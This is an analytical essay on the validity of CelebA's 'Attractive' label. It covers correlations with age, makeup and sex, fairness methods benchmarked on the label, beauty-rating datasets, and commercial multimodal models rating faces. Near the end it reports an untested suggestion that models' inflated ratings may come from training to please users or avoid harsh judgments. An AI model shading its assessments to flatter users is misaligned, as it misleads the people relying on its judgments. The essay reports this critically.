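*Server, server in the cloud* came to the opposite conclusion, calling Attractive "by and large an independent feature". But Torfason and colleagues predicted the label from the other 39 with 78% accuracy. If it were independent of them, no classifier could use them to do much better than 51%.

Part of the answer is that their simple network seemed to do well on other attributes only because one answer was right for most of the photographs. Their larger network, Inception, had already learned to recognise everyday objects from more than a million images. The researchers used it to extract features from CelebA's photographs and trained a classifier on those features. With 15,000 training photographs, it reached 76.3% accuracy on Attractive, 25 percentage points better than giving the same answer for every photograph. The gain was about 6 points for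 Young and zero for Eyeglasses, while Chubby and Goatee scored below a constant answer. If the test photographs had the same proportion of each label as CelebA, this network learned Attractive best of the five reported attributes.

The paper's other evidence was a shaded map of how often each pair of attributes occurs together, in which no attribute was obviously linked to Attractive. But a map of pairs can't show how well many moderately related attributes predict the label together, and shading makes even a substantial link easy to miss. For example, women appear in 58% of all CelebA images and 77% of those marked attractive.

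The researchers also built a decision tree, which sorts photographs by a series of yes-or-no questions about the other attributes. They took the tree as confirmation that Attractive had no clear associations, but did not report how accurately it predicted the label. Torfason and colleagues measured that kind of accuracy in their experiment. The narrower claim that no single attribute accounts for the label still holds. Perceived sex comes closer than the map suggested, but predicting the label from it alone is wrong for about 30% of the images.

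### Youth, makeup and ageing

Park and He examined which kinds of appearance correlate with the label. They started from a claim in media studies that women's beauty is tied more closely to youth than men's is. Comparing how often women and men receive the label can't test this claim, because women could receive it more often and still face a narrower standard.

Park and He first calculated the correlation between each pair of the 39 other attributes across all 202,599 images. They then used a clustering procedure to group attributes that tend to occur together, and chose seven bundles as a compromise between tight groups and readable ones. They assigned each image to the bundle with the largest share of its attributes present. A photograph with 8 of the first bundle's 16 attributes and 2 of the sixth bundle's 14 would normally go into the first. This method favors bundles with one attribute.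 For example, a young woman with makeup, earrings and a hat would normally go into the hat bundle, because its only attribute is present.

Next they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model had separate estimates for women and men in each bundle, so the estimated probabilities equal the share of images marked attractive in each of the 14 groups. The table gives these shares, calculated from the published coefficients.

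| Bundle | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling | 0.747 | 0.284 |
| 2. Brown hair and bangs | 0.604 | 0.404 |
| 3. Pale skin | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| 4. Narrow eyes and blurry image | 0.270 | 0.100 |
| 5. Black hair, straight hair and bushy eyebrows | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| 6. Ageing, facial hair and body size | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| 7. Wearing a hat | 0.346 | 0.135 |

The sixth bundle also contains Eyeglasses, Wearing Necktie and Male. It is the only one in which men are marked attractive more often than women. Park and He compare it with the first bundle using odds, the chance of a "true" label divided by the chance of a "false" one. The odds in the sixth bundle are about a fiftieth of those in the first for women, and a little over a quarter for men. The relative drop is about 13 times as large for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 28.

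This bundle contains very few images of women. Park and He do not give the number, but their coefficient and its standard error imply about 119, of which 7 are marked attractive. The true share of women's images marked attractive could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%, a range that includes the men's figure of 9.9%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats every image as independent, while CelebA has about 20 photographs of each celebrity. The evidence that the share drops more steeply for women than for men is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it ends up lower for women.

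Including the Male label in the bundle might have produced the pattern, so Park and He repeated the clustering without that label. The new bundle had 21,030 images, only 255 of which showed women, and the drop was again steeper for women.

Another weakness of the comparison is that women and men in the same bundle may look quite different. The first bundle probably includes men because they are young, smiling and clean-shaven, and women often because they are also wearing makeup. Park and He therefore make no causal claim. Their results don't show whether two comparable people would receive different labels because of their perceived sex, or what the workers intended.

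They also trained separate labels-only classifiers for women and men and estimated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. Being marked Chubby lowered the predictions for women but was neutral or slightly favourable for men. Smiling generally raised women's predictions and lowered men's. These contributions are relative to each classifier's own starting point, and they don't always match the regression. For example, Pale Skin had a stronger positive association for men than for women in the regression, but the opposite was true in the classifiers.

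Park and He trained an image classifier and mapped the regions that most affected its output. They used the 64 highest-scoring images in each of four groups. The regions were in the centre of the face for young women and mostly on the upper forehead for older men. The maps don't show what the classifier detected there. Its accuracy was highest for older men, at 92%, against 81% for young women, but this may only reflect the base rate, since older men rarely have the label.

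### Are these correlations mistakes?

A defender of the label could reply that age and grooming affect how attractive people look to others, which is partly why people wear makeup. An accurate record of impressions should then correlate with both, and removing the correlation would make the record less accurate.

This reply is sound but limited. Jacobs and Wallach count a correlation as a problem only when it is stronger or weaker than the relationship between the constructs would justify. For example, they would expect socioeconomic status to correlate somewhat with gender because of the pay gap, but would find a perfect correlation suspicious. Nobody has established how closely attractiveness and makeup should correlate in celebrity photographs, so the labels-only score of 78% doesn't prove that the workers made mistakes. If the label is supposed to record how certain workers responded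 to certain pictures, it may do that well.

The reply gives less support for treating the label as a lasting property of a person's face, because makeup washes off. It also doesn't explain why women have the label so much more often than men. The workers may have found the women more attractive, or magazines may have chosen more flattering pictures of them. Or the workers may have applied a stricter threshold to men, or thought of "attractive" as a word mainly for women. Each of these would produce the same labels, so comparing the two rates can't measure how attractive the two groups looked.

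The reply also doesn't cover image quality. Women in the bundle of narrow eyes and blurry images have the label 27% of the time, compared with 75% in the first bundle. *CAST*, by Robbins, Zhou and colleagues, used software to score attributes in WebFace42M, a much larger collection of faces. Attractive correlated at −0.49 with Blurry, almost as strongly as it did with Young (0.57). Its highest correlation was 0.72, with Wearing Lipstick. These scores aren't the CelebA workers' own answers, but they suggest that a classifier may rate people as less attractive when their photographs are out of focus.

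Researchers could use CelebA to compare photographs of the same woman with and without heavy makeup, or in and out of focus, so that her underlying face stayed nearly constant. Park and He recommend matched comparisons and analyses that take repeated identities into account. The results might understate the effects of makeup and focus, since the workers may have copied labels from one photograph of a celebrity to the next. Asking a new panel to rate the same pictures would avoid this, and would also show whether other people give makeup as much weight as CelebA's workers apparently did.

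### Evidence from outside the dataset

For Jacobs and Wallach, a measurement has predictive validity if it predicts related properties that played no part in making it. A good measurement of height, for example, should be somewhat predictive of weight, because taller people tend to weigh more. A classifier's 81% accuracy on CelebA's test photographs does not show this kind of validity, because the test labels come from the same source as the labels it learned from. A suitable test for CelebA might be whether people marked attractive win more modelling contracts, or whether viewers choose to look at their pictures for longer. CelebA's auditors do not seem to have tried anything like this. Mannering and colleagues' experiment with edited faces came nearest, but its image-quality scores were also the output of software.

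The label does better on hypothesis validity. Psychologists and media scholars would expect young faces to be labelled attractive more often, and they are. Park and He's results also fit the theory that ageing counts against women more than men. Because that theory describes a social norm, the fit is good evidence that the label records culturally typical judgments, and a reason not to treat it as a neutral measurement of beauty.

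To assess consequential validity, Jacobs and Wallach ask how using a measurement changes the world and whether people want the result. They advise against using a measurement where its consequences would compromise values people wish to uphold. Lingenfelter describes one consequence, from an image-generation experiment by Prabhu and colleagues. Increasing the influence of labels such as "attractive" and "wearing lipstick" made generated faces look like blond, white women. A developer who offered this setting as a way to make any face more attractive would apply the dataset's associations to people of every appearance.

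*Server, server in the cloud* suggests, but doesn't test, a subtler effect it calls computational ageism. Software can estimate age more reliably than beauty, so developers may come to use youth as a substitute for beauty, and users may come to equate beauty with youth. Park and He say their own findings don't establish psychological harm. They suggest that future studies test whether seeing attractiveness predictions strengthens people's belief in gendered beauty norms, or makes them feel devalued, even when the predictions match the labels.

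## Can fairness methods repair an attractiveness classifier?

CelebA's workers marked women "attractive" far more often than men, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups, have developed many methods for narrowing such gaps and often test them on this label. A typical experiment predicts Attractive and treats perceived sex as the *protected attribute*, the characteristic that shouldn't affect the result. The researchers try to reduce some difference between the classifier's results for women and men while losing as little accuracy as possible. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, lists more than a dozen fairness papers that use CelebA for various purposes, although it describes attributes such as Attractive as "highly subjective".

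### Why researchers chose this label

*Fairness GAN*, an early example from IBM, trained one network to generate new faces and labels. It trained a second network to predict each person's sex from the label, and trained the first to make those predictions fail. The IBM researchers admitted that the Attractive label had shortcomings, but chose it because it was the only attribute in the commonly used face datasets that recorded a human decision about quality. They treated it "just like a hiring decision".

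Later papers mostly give a statistical reason for their choice of attributes. In *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022), Park, Lee and colleagues chose the attributes most strongly correlated with perceived sex and age. They left out the most extreme cases, such as Heavy Makeup, because only 22 men in the test set wear it. Their network learns by comparing photographs, and they had it contrast "attractive" faces only with "not attractive" faces of the same sex, so that recognising a person's sex would not help.

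In *SHaSaM*, Majee and Iyer (2026) kept the same targets and trained on the photographs that are hardest to separate. They reduced the difference between the sexes in equalised odds, a fairness measure, from 27.8 to 5.5 points, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.3%. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) used demographic parity instead. Their method lets the owner of a trained classifier trade fairness against accuracy by moving the cut-off for each sex.

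### Two definitions of fairness

*Demographic parity* requires a classifier to give the favourable answer to the same share of each group:

P(called attractive | woman) = P(called attractive | man)

*Equalised odds* requires the classifier to call the same share of women and men attractive among people labelled attractive, and also among people labelled not attractive. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires this only among people labelled attractive.

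Suppose a test set has 100 women and 100 men, and 68 of the women and 28 of the men are labelled attractive, which is close to the rates in CelebA's training set. The table shows three possible classifiers, with the figures for women first.

| Classifier | Called attractive | Called attractive, among those labelled attractive | Called attractive, among those labelled not attractive | Agreement with labels |
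|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 68% / 28% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| Calls 48 of each sex attractive | 48% / 48% | 71% / 100% | 0% / 28% | 80% |
| Calls everyone attractive | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 48% |

The classifier that copies every label satisfies equalised odds exactly, whatever the labels are. If the workers had marked every woman over 40 "not attractive" and ignored men's ages, a perfect copy of their labels would do the same and still have an equalised-odds gap of zero. Equalised odds can show that a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another, but it counts only disagreements with the labels as mistakes, so it can't detect a double standard in the labels themselves, such as the steeper penalty for ageing that Park and He found for women.

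Calling everyone attractive satisfies both definitions, but such a classifier is useless. No useful classifier can satisfy both when the groups' label rates differ. If equalised odds holds, with a true positive rate of T and a false positive rate of F for both sexes, then

parity gap = (0.68 − 0.28) × (T − F)

This difference is zero only if T equals F, which means the classifier's answers are unrelated to the labels. At T = 0.8 and F = 0.2, the share of women it calls attractive would still be 24 percentage points higher than the share of men.

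Parity also reduces accuracy. In the example, the predictions of any classifier that achieves parity must differ from at least 40 of the 200 labels. With CelebA's actual proportions of women and men, the highest possible accuracy with parity is about 83%, even for a classifier given every label. Real methods are less accurate. The figures in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) imply that its method cut the parity gap from about 52 percentage points to 1, while accuracy fell from 78% to 65%.

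### What would equal rates achieve?

Demographic parity does not depend on the labels being correct, so in principle it could undo a bias in them. If the workers had simply applied a stricter threshold to men, lowering the classifier's cut-off for men would be a reasonable correction. But the labels alone are not enough to confirm that explanation, and equalising the rates means assuming it.

Equal rates between the sexes also do not broaden the standard applied within each sex, and could narrow it. One way to reach parity is to raise the cut-off for women, which removes the label from the lowest-scoring women who had it. These are likely to include many of the older women and those without makeup. A developer can treat age as a protected attribute alongside sex, as Majee and Iyer did in one experiment. The equalised-odds gap fell from 31.3 to 14.6 points, but this gap again measures errors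 against the workers' own answers.

A classifier can have a small reported fairness gap and still call far more women than men attractive. *Fairness GAN* reports a demographic parity gap of only 0.045 before any correction because it subtracts the two groups' error rates rather than the shares called attractive. Its other figures imply that the uncorrected classifier called about 71% of women and 21% of men attractive. After training for parity, the shares were about 71% and 32%. Much of the increase for men came from those labelled not attractive, among whom the share the classifier called attractive rose from 9% to 24%. The overall error rate rose from 20% to 29%.

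The method also gave the generated men fuller lips, bigger eyes and softer jaws on average. When the researchers treated skin tone instead of sex as the protected attribute, the average "attractive" dark-skinned face in one version came out slightly lighter than the average "attractive" light-skinned one. The classifier's gap in equal opportunity narrowed, but making dark-skinned people lighter in the dataset is a questionable way to address discrimination against them.

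The comparison with hiring is misleading here. An employer who equalises hiring rates gives jobs to people who would otherwise have missed out, whereas nobody in CelebA receives anything when a classifier calls them attractive. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish *allocational harm*, in which people unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, from *representational harm*, which affects how society regards a group. They study software that adds descriptive tags to images, and identify four kinds of representational harm:

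- reifying a group, by treating its boundaries as natural and fixed;
- stereotyping it;
- demeaning it, by suggesting that its members deserve less respect;
- erasing it, by failing to recognise its members or what matters to them.

One of their examples of demeaning a group is software that applies the tag "beautiful" to fewer images of that group. This casts the group as less worthy of esteem and reinforces beliefs about which features are beautiful. Their examples of stereotyping include software that tends to tag men with professions and women with descriptions of their appearance. They consider this harmful even if every tag is correct, because it implies that looks matter more for women.

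CelebA's gap between men and women can be read as a harm to either group. The fairness paper *FAIRER* (2023) describes the problem as a model prone to predict that men are less attractive, which treats men as the group harmed. If the harm is that people judge women by their looks, then women are the group harmed, and calling more men attractive does little for them. Katzman and colleagues argue that researchers should name the harm they have in mind, because a measurement alone doesn't reveal it. They also warn that forcing groups to have similar tags can be a form of erasure, since it can hide how group membership affects people's lives. Their argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements of how viewers respond to tags, but it explains why a classifier with a parity score of zero could still be harmful.

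### Mixing in formulas for beauty

If the workers' opinions are the problem, one could add labels that don't come from opinions. Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*, tried this with three geometric theories of beauty. The first holds that an attractive face has proportions close to the golden ratio, about 1.618. The second is based on the symmetry of the two halves of the face. The third uses the neoclassical canons, rules of proportion that Renaissance artists followed to draw beautiful faces.

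Kolling and colleagues discarded photographs taken from too far to the side, which left 137,048 for training. Software located points on each face, such as the eyes, and calculated how far the face was from each theory's ideal. Faces within a chosen distance got the label "attractive". The researchers then trained one network on each theory's labels and one on the workers' labels, and combined the four outputs in a weighted sum. They tried more than 10,000 sets of weights.

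The network trained on the workers' labels was 80.7% accurate, with a gap of 0.29 between women's and men's false negative rates. One combination reduced the gap to 0.17 and kept accuracy at about 80%, while another reduced it to 0.05 but lowered accuracy to about 71%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same results table lists a gap of only 0.176 in the original network's true positive rates, which by definition should equal the gap in false negative rates.

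It is also unclear whether geometry is what narrowed the gap between the sexes. Alone, the geometric networks agreed with the workers' labels only 43% to 56% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. Their gaps were small, at 0.08 to 0.18, but coin flips would produce no gap. Adding answers that are nearly unrelated to the labels may narrow the gap just by diluting the original network's predictions. Mixing in networks trained on random labels would be a good test of this.

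The choice of formula for the geometric labels determines who benefits, although Kolling and colleagues call the labels "objective" and two computers applying the same formula will get the same answer. The table shows the share of each sex that each method labels attractive, calculated from their published figures at the cut-off that divides the faces most evenly.

| Source of label | Women | Men |
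|---|---|---|
| CelebA's workers | 69% | 30% |
| Golden ratio | 58% | 41% |
| Symmetry | 50% | 51% |
| Neoclassical canons | 43% | 65% |

The golden ratio favours women, the canons favour men, and symmetry treats them almost equally. Someone has to decide which of these results is fair before choosing a formula. Kolling and colleagues also chose the cut-offs without a theoretical basis, setting them to split the faces roughly evenly. Relaxing the canons' cut-off from 0.26 to 0.30 raises the share of faces classed as attractive from 29% to 60%. The researchers also rely on human opinion to justify the formulas, citing studies in which the formulas correlated with people's ratings.

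### Is the label only a test bed?

Kolling and colleagues say they used attractiveness as a means rather than an end, and do not want to encourage anyone to infer it without consent. Many fairness researchers could give a similar defence. To compare methods, they need a large dataset and a target that differs sharply between groups. The Attractive label offers both, and its values are split almost evenly. On this view, whether the label measures beauty would matter only if someone used the resulting classifier on people.

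The defence works for a narrow claim, for example that a method reduces a particular gap on a particular set of labels. But readers want to know which method to use for loans or medical diagnoses, so the results need to carry over to those tasks.

The rankings of fairness methods on CelebA's Attractive label carry over only partly to other tasks. Sakata and Fukuchi tested five methods on four datasets and scored them by how well they combined accuracy with parity across a range of settings. FairBiNN, an existing method, came fourth on CelebA but first at predicting both age from faces and re-offending from the COMPAS dataset, although the margins on COMPAS were small compared with the variation between runs. Their own method came first, second or third on every dataset, and the weakest method on CelebA was also the weakest on the other three. An experiment on Attractive might therefore identify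 a very poor method, but it is a less reliable guide to the best one.

These datasets differ in many ways besides the target, so comparisons within CelebA are more informative. In Majee and Iyer's results, a method called MFD had a gap of 7.4 points on Attractive, compared with 15.1 to 24.9 for three older methods. On Bags Under Eyes, MFD had a larger gap than all three. Majee and Iyer's own method did best on both. But Bags Under Eyes is also a matter of judgment, so this comparison doesn't show how the methods perform when labels can be checked against an objective standard.

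Findings about how much accuracy fairness methods sacrifice transfer least well from other attributes to Attractive. The accuracy a classifier must lose to reach parity depends on how much the groups' label rates differ, and for Attractive they differ by 40 percentage points. With Smiling as the target, *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors* (2022) found that some methods made a classifier fairer without reducing its accuracy.

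*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) already uses other targets, Straight Hair and Smiling, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses Wavy Hair. These are easier to check than beauty but still have many borderline cases. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorted CelebA's attributes by how many photographs fall near a classifier's dividing line. Attractive, Smiling and both hair textures had many such photographs, while Eyeglasses, Bangs, Wearing Hat and Blond Hair had few. Having few borderline photographs doesn't guarantee accurate labels, though, since Bald is also in the second group and many of its labels are wrong.

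Blond Hair looks like the best replacement. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) measured the gap between the sexes in how often a classifier's positive predictions were correct. For Eyeglasses the gap was only 0.004, so a fairness method has almost nothing to repair. For Blond Hair it was 0.119, and the paper's method reduced it to 0.028 with accuracy still at about 96%. The main drawback is that CelebA has few blond men, so estimates for them are less precise. Someone would also need to audit the labels first.

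Predicting a visible trait, such as hair color, also allows experiments that make little sense for attractiveness. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used an image editor to turn women in CelebA into men and men into women, had annotators check that their other features stayed the same, and kept the original labels. Anyone can confirm that a blond woman is still blond after the edit, but keeping her Attractive label assumes that CelebA's workers would have given the male version the same label.

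## Do newer models rate attractiveness more validly?

Unlike CelebA, newer datasets contain dozens of graded ratings for each face. Models trained on them, and some general-purpose multimodal models, can now match a panel's average ratings more closely than a typical panel member does. Whether this makes their scores valid depends on what the scores are meant to measure.

### Learning a panel's average

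Most beauty-score models now use *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 5,500 photographs of people aged 15 to 60, all facing the camera with neutral expressions. The photographs show 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, and 750 Caucasians of each sex. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 scored them from 1 to 5. About a tenth of the faces appeared twice, and volunteers whose two sets of scores correlated at less than 0.7 had to rate those faces again.

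The target is therefore much clearer than CelebA's, and an average of 60 ratings is very reliable. Liang and colleagues' best predictions from facial proportions correlated with the averages at 0.67, while their best neural network reached 0.90. More recently, *FairViT-GAN* (Boukhari, 2025) reported 0.923 and *SynergyNet* (2025) reported 0.924. The highest figure in Rao and colleagues' comparison is 0.939.

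These gains matter little to someone who wants to know what a particular person thinks. Even a perfect model of the average rating would typically correlate with one rater's scores at about 0.58. A model that correlates with the average at 0.90 would reach roughly 0.90 × 0.58, or 0.52, and one at 0.939 would reach roughly 0.54.

It also matters whose average ratings the model has learned to predict. *Artificial intelligence for facial attractiveness assessment in orthodontics* describes a model for assessing Caucasian faces, which its developers trained and tested on the 1,500 Caucasian faces in SCUT-FBP5500. But Liang and colleagues describe the dataset's raters as Asian. An orthodontist who wants to know how a patient will look to people in Denmark, for example, would get a prediction of what young Asian volunteers would think. The two may be similar, since average ratings agree well across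 cultures, but testing the model on more ratings from the same volunteers can't show whether they are.

Boukhari tried to make a model fairer by training a second network to identify people's ethnicity from the model's features, while training the model to make this difficult. The difference in average error between Asian and Caucasian faces fell by 82.9%. The second network identified ethnicity correctly only 52.1% of the time, which Boukhari treats as close to guessing. But about 73% of the faces in the dataset are Asian, so always answering "Asian" would have been right far more often, and the second network may just have learned badly. The errors are also measured against the same 60 volunteers' ratings, so any ethnic preference those volunteers shared would count as correct.

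### A more diverse dataset

*MEBeauty* (Lebedeva, Guo and Ying, 2022) widened the range of both faces and raters. The current release has about 2,500 photographs of people from six ethnic groups. 593 people from different backgrounds rated them from 1 to 10, giving 68,868 ratings, or about 28 per photograph. Each face had a different set of raters, so a face could get a high average just because its raters were generous. The latest scores correct for this, which changes some by as much as 1.2 points. Unlike CelebA, the dataset keeps every individual rating, with a code for the rater.

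Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, expected this diversity to produce a fairer model. They converted the scores in SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty to a scale from 0 to 1 and trained the same kind of network separately on each dataset. They applied the two models to about 85,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset designed to represent seven ethnic groups evenly. The table gives the average score for each group.

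| Group in FairFace | Model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 | Model trained on MEBeauty |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |

The first model's scores differed significantly between the groups in 20 of the 21 possible pairs, and the second model's scores did in 19. Hamel and Busch concluded that the more diverse dataset had not removed the differences, and that bias was worse on FairFace than on the smaller datasets.

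The first conclusion is right, but the differences are small, and with 85,000 photographs even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The SCUT-trained model's largest gap is 0.045, less than a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. Hamel and Busch's test statistics imply that ethnic group accounts for about 2% of the variation in how either model ranks the FairFace photographs, compared with about 9% when they applied the SCUT-trained model to MEBeauty's photographs.

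A difference in average scores also doesn't show that a model is wrong. Error is the gap between a model's score and people's ratings, and FairFace has no attractiveness ratings. In Hamel and Busch's tests on rated faces, groups with similar average scores had different errors. The SCUT-trained model gave MEBeauty's Asian and Black faces the same average score, 0.56, which was 0.02 below MEBeauty's own ratings for the Asian faces and 0.04 above them for the Black faces. In the reverse test, the MEBeauty-trained model gave SCUT-FBP5500's Asian and Caucasian faces almost equal averages, but it overestimated the Asian faces by 0.072 and the Caucasian faces by 0.038. Even these errors show only that a model trained on one panel's ratings disagreed with another panel.

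The order of the groups in the table is more revealing because it differs between the models. East Asian faces have the third-lowest average from one model and the highest from the other. Both models rated the same photographs, so differences in the pictures alone can't explain the change. The scores depend on the faces and raters used to train the model.

### Asking a general-purpose model

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial multimodal models on 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). All five researchers work for QOVES, a company that sells personalised beauty advice.

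A multimodal model may give the same photograph a different score each time. Grandas and colleagues therefore averaged each model's answers over enough runs to reach a reliability of about 0.95. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how well a single answer would correlate with the human average, based on their results and the usual correction for noise.

| Source | Average rating | Consistency between single answers | Answers averaged per face | Estimated correlation of one answer with the human average |
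|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 3.02 | not measured | 1 | 0.59 (measured) |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.79 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.79 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.32 | 41 | 0.34 |

When each model's repeated answers were averaged, ratings from GPT, Claude and Gemini correlated with the average human rating at 0.74 to 0.76, and Grok's at 0.58. A typical person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.59. This comparison favours the models, since each person rated each face only once. On the estimates in the table, single answers from GPT, Claude or Gemini would still correlate more strongly with the human average than a typical person's ratings, but by a smaller margin. Single answers from Grok would correlate much less strongly than a typical person's.

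Doing better than one person is also fairly easy, because two raters in this study correlated at 0.35 on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two people's ratings would correlate with the overall average at about 0.72, and the average of three people's at about 0.79. Even with repeated answers, the three better models' correlations fall between these two values.

The models agreed poorly with people on the actual scores. The models' average score was 4.71, while the human raters' was 3.02. Grandas and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which falls when two raters use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the faces identically. It was 0.27 between two people and 0.08 to 0.19 between a model and a person. A 5 from one of these models therefore doesn't mean that people would also give a 5.

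It is less clear that the human level is correct. The scale compares each face with an average face, yet the human raters placed the typical face in the set almost a point below the midpoint. The models may have been comparing the photographs with a different range of faces. Grandas and colleagues also suggest that training may have led the models to give ratings that please users or avoid harsh judgments, but they tested none of these explanations. Some models refused to rate faces until the researchers added an instruction to reply only with a number.

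OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently but aren't necessarily more accurate. Kalra and Peterson (2019), in *Photofeeler-D3*, trained a network on votes from Photofeeler, a website where people upload dating photos for others to rate. Peterson co-founded the company. The network's scores correlated at 0.81 with the human ratings of the same 102 faces, higher than any of the general-purpose models achieved seven years later. For attractiveness alone, the network is as accurate as between five and six human votes. The paper's figure of ten votes is an average across ratings of how smart, trustworthy and attractive people look.

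*Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs* (Kramer, 2025) found weaker agreement than Grandas and colleagues did. ChatGPT and 63 people rated 40 white faces (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*). ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the human average and at 0.64 with its own ratings on a second attempt. If Kramer had averaged enough repeated answers to match the reliability of the ratings in Grandas and colleagues' study, the correlation with the human average would have risen to about 0.63, closing half of the gap between the two studies. The rest of the gap could come from better models or a more varied set of faces.

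In another of Kramer's experiments, ChatGPT chose between a face that people had rated high for attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness and one they had rated low. Its choices matched the ratings for more than 85% of 360 pairs. These comparisons were easy, so the result is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT judges faces in the middle of the range. Kramer also found a halo effect, with ChatGPT tending to attribute other positive traits to the more attractive faces.

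A model's agreement with people doesn't show which features of a face it responds to. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) studied these responses in CLIP, an earlier model that learns to match images with captions. They measured how strongly it associated 18,000 computer-generated faces with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Because the faces were artificial, the researchers could compare versions of a face that differed in only one feature, such as age, smile or lighting. They didn't test attractiveness or collect human ratings, so their experiment can't show how accurate CLIP is.

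Changing the smile affected CLIP's associations more than changing the person's age, and changing the lighting had about as much effect as changing age. CLIP associated Black women with competence less than any other group when they frowned and more than any other group when they smiled. Hausladen and colleagues found patterns like these much harder to see in photographs from FairFace, where expression and lighting vary freely. If beauty-score models are similarly sensitive, average scores on FairFace could hide differences in how a model treats each group, and could also suggest differences that actually come from the photographs.

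### Is predicting the average enough?

A defender of these models could argue that being attractive just means looking good to other people. On this view, a model that predicts the average opinion well also measures attractiveness well, and a model that predicts the average opinion better than one person does also rates attractiveness better than that person.

For some purposes, newer models do rate attractiveness more validly. If a psychologist wants to know which of two sets of photographs the SCUT-FBP5500 volunteers would prefer on average, a correlation of 0.94 is strong evidence that the model's scores are valid, and they are a better guide than one volunteer's opinion. These models' scores have been compared with a proper panel's ratings, which nobody has done for CelebA.

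But people in such studies normally rate how attractive they themselves find a face, whereas the model predicts the average rating. Someone who likes a face that others don't has made no mistake. The correlation of 0.59 between individuals and the average therefore partly reflects personal taste. A model can predict the average better than individual ratings do without being a better measure of who is attractive.

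Grandas and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. GPT, Claude and Gemini correlated with individuals at 0.43 to 0.46, higher than the 0.35 between two people. The models did better because averaging had removed much of the noise from their scores, whereas each person's ratings contain both noise and private taste. A model that doesn't tailor its scores to each person could not do much better than the human average, which correlates with individuals at 0.59.

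The defender's definition also makes attractiveness depend on the raters. A different panel could give the same photograph a different average, as the two orderings of the FairFace groups suggest. A model trained on ratings from sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 can support the claim that those volunteers would give this photograph about 3.4. Shortening that to "this woman is a 3.4" leaves out both the volunteers and the photograph. Lebedeva makes the same distinction in the notes to *MEBeauty*, warning that a model trained on the dataset predicts "what these raters said, not a property of anyone shown".

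It is hard to say whose opinion a multimodal model's score represents, because the score comes from an unknown mixture of pictures, captions and later training. Grandas and colleagues could show only that the scores resemble the average ratings of one panel, whose members were 27 years old on average and 62% female, and whose ethnicity nobody recorded. The models also systematically underestimated the gap between this panel's ratings of men and women. The panel rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. The smaller gap is an error as a prediction of the panel's ratings, though some users may prefer it as fairer.

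### People far from the average

The average rating is least useful to people with unusual taste. If someone's ratings correlate with the panel's average at only 0.2, even a perfect prediction of that average would account for 4% of the variation in their ratings, so more accurate beauty-score models wouldn't help them.

*Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness* (2019) describes an experiment in which people adjusted a face towards their own ideal. Different people consistently arrived at different kinds of face, so the average of their ideals might be a face that none of them would have chosen.

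Larger training sets may not solve this either. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a study in which Wolfe and colleagues compared 43 versions of CLIP with human impressions of faces. The models matched human judgments best on the impressions people agreed about most. Models trained on more data also picked up subtler impressions, but these were still widespread associations rather than individual taste.

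A model can learn private taste if it has ratings from the person concerned. Kalra and Peterson's network predicts how each voter would score a photo, then averages its predictions for 200 randomly chosen voters. In a smaller test, this improved the correlation with the average rating from 0.51 to 0.55. The network thus learns something about individual tastes, but averaging removes them from its final score. Other researchers could use MEBeauty's individual ratings to build models whose scores preserve these differences.

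People whose looks are unusual have a different problem, because the models were trained on few faces like theirs. SCUT-FBP5500 has no Black faces, so a model trained only on this dataset is extrapolating when it scores a Black person. The typical error of Hamel and Busch's SCUT-trained model rose from 0.09 on its own dataset to 0.15 on MEBeauty, although some of the increase must come from the change of raters. Grandas and colleagues' set had only 13 Black and 9 East Asian faces, so a correlation of 0.75 across all 102 faces is very little evidence of how well the models rank faces within either group.

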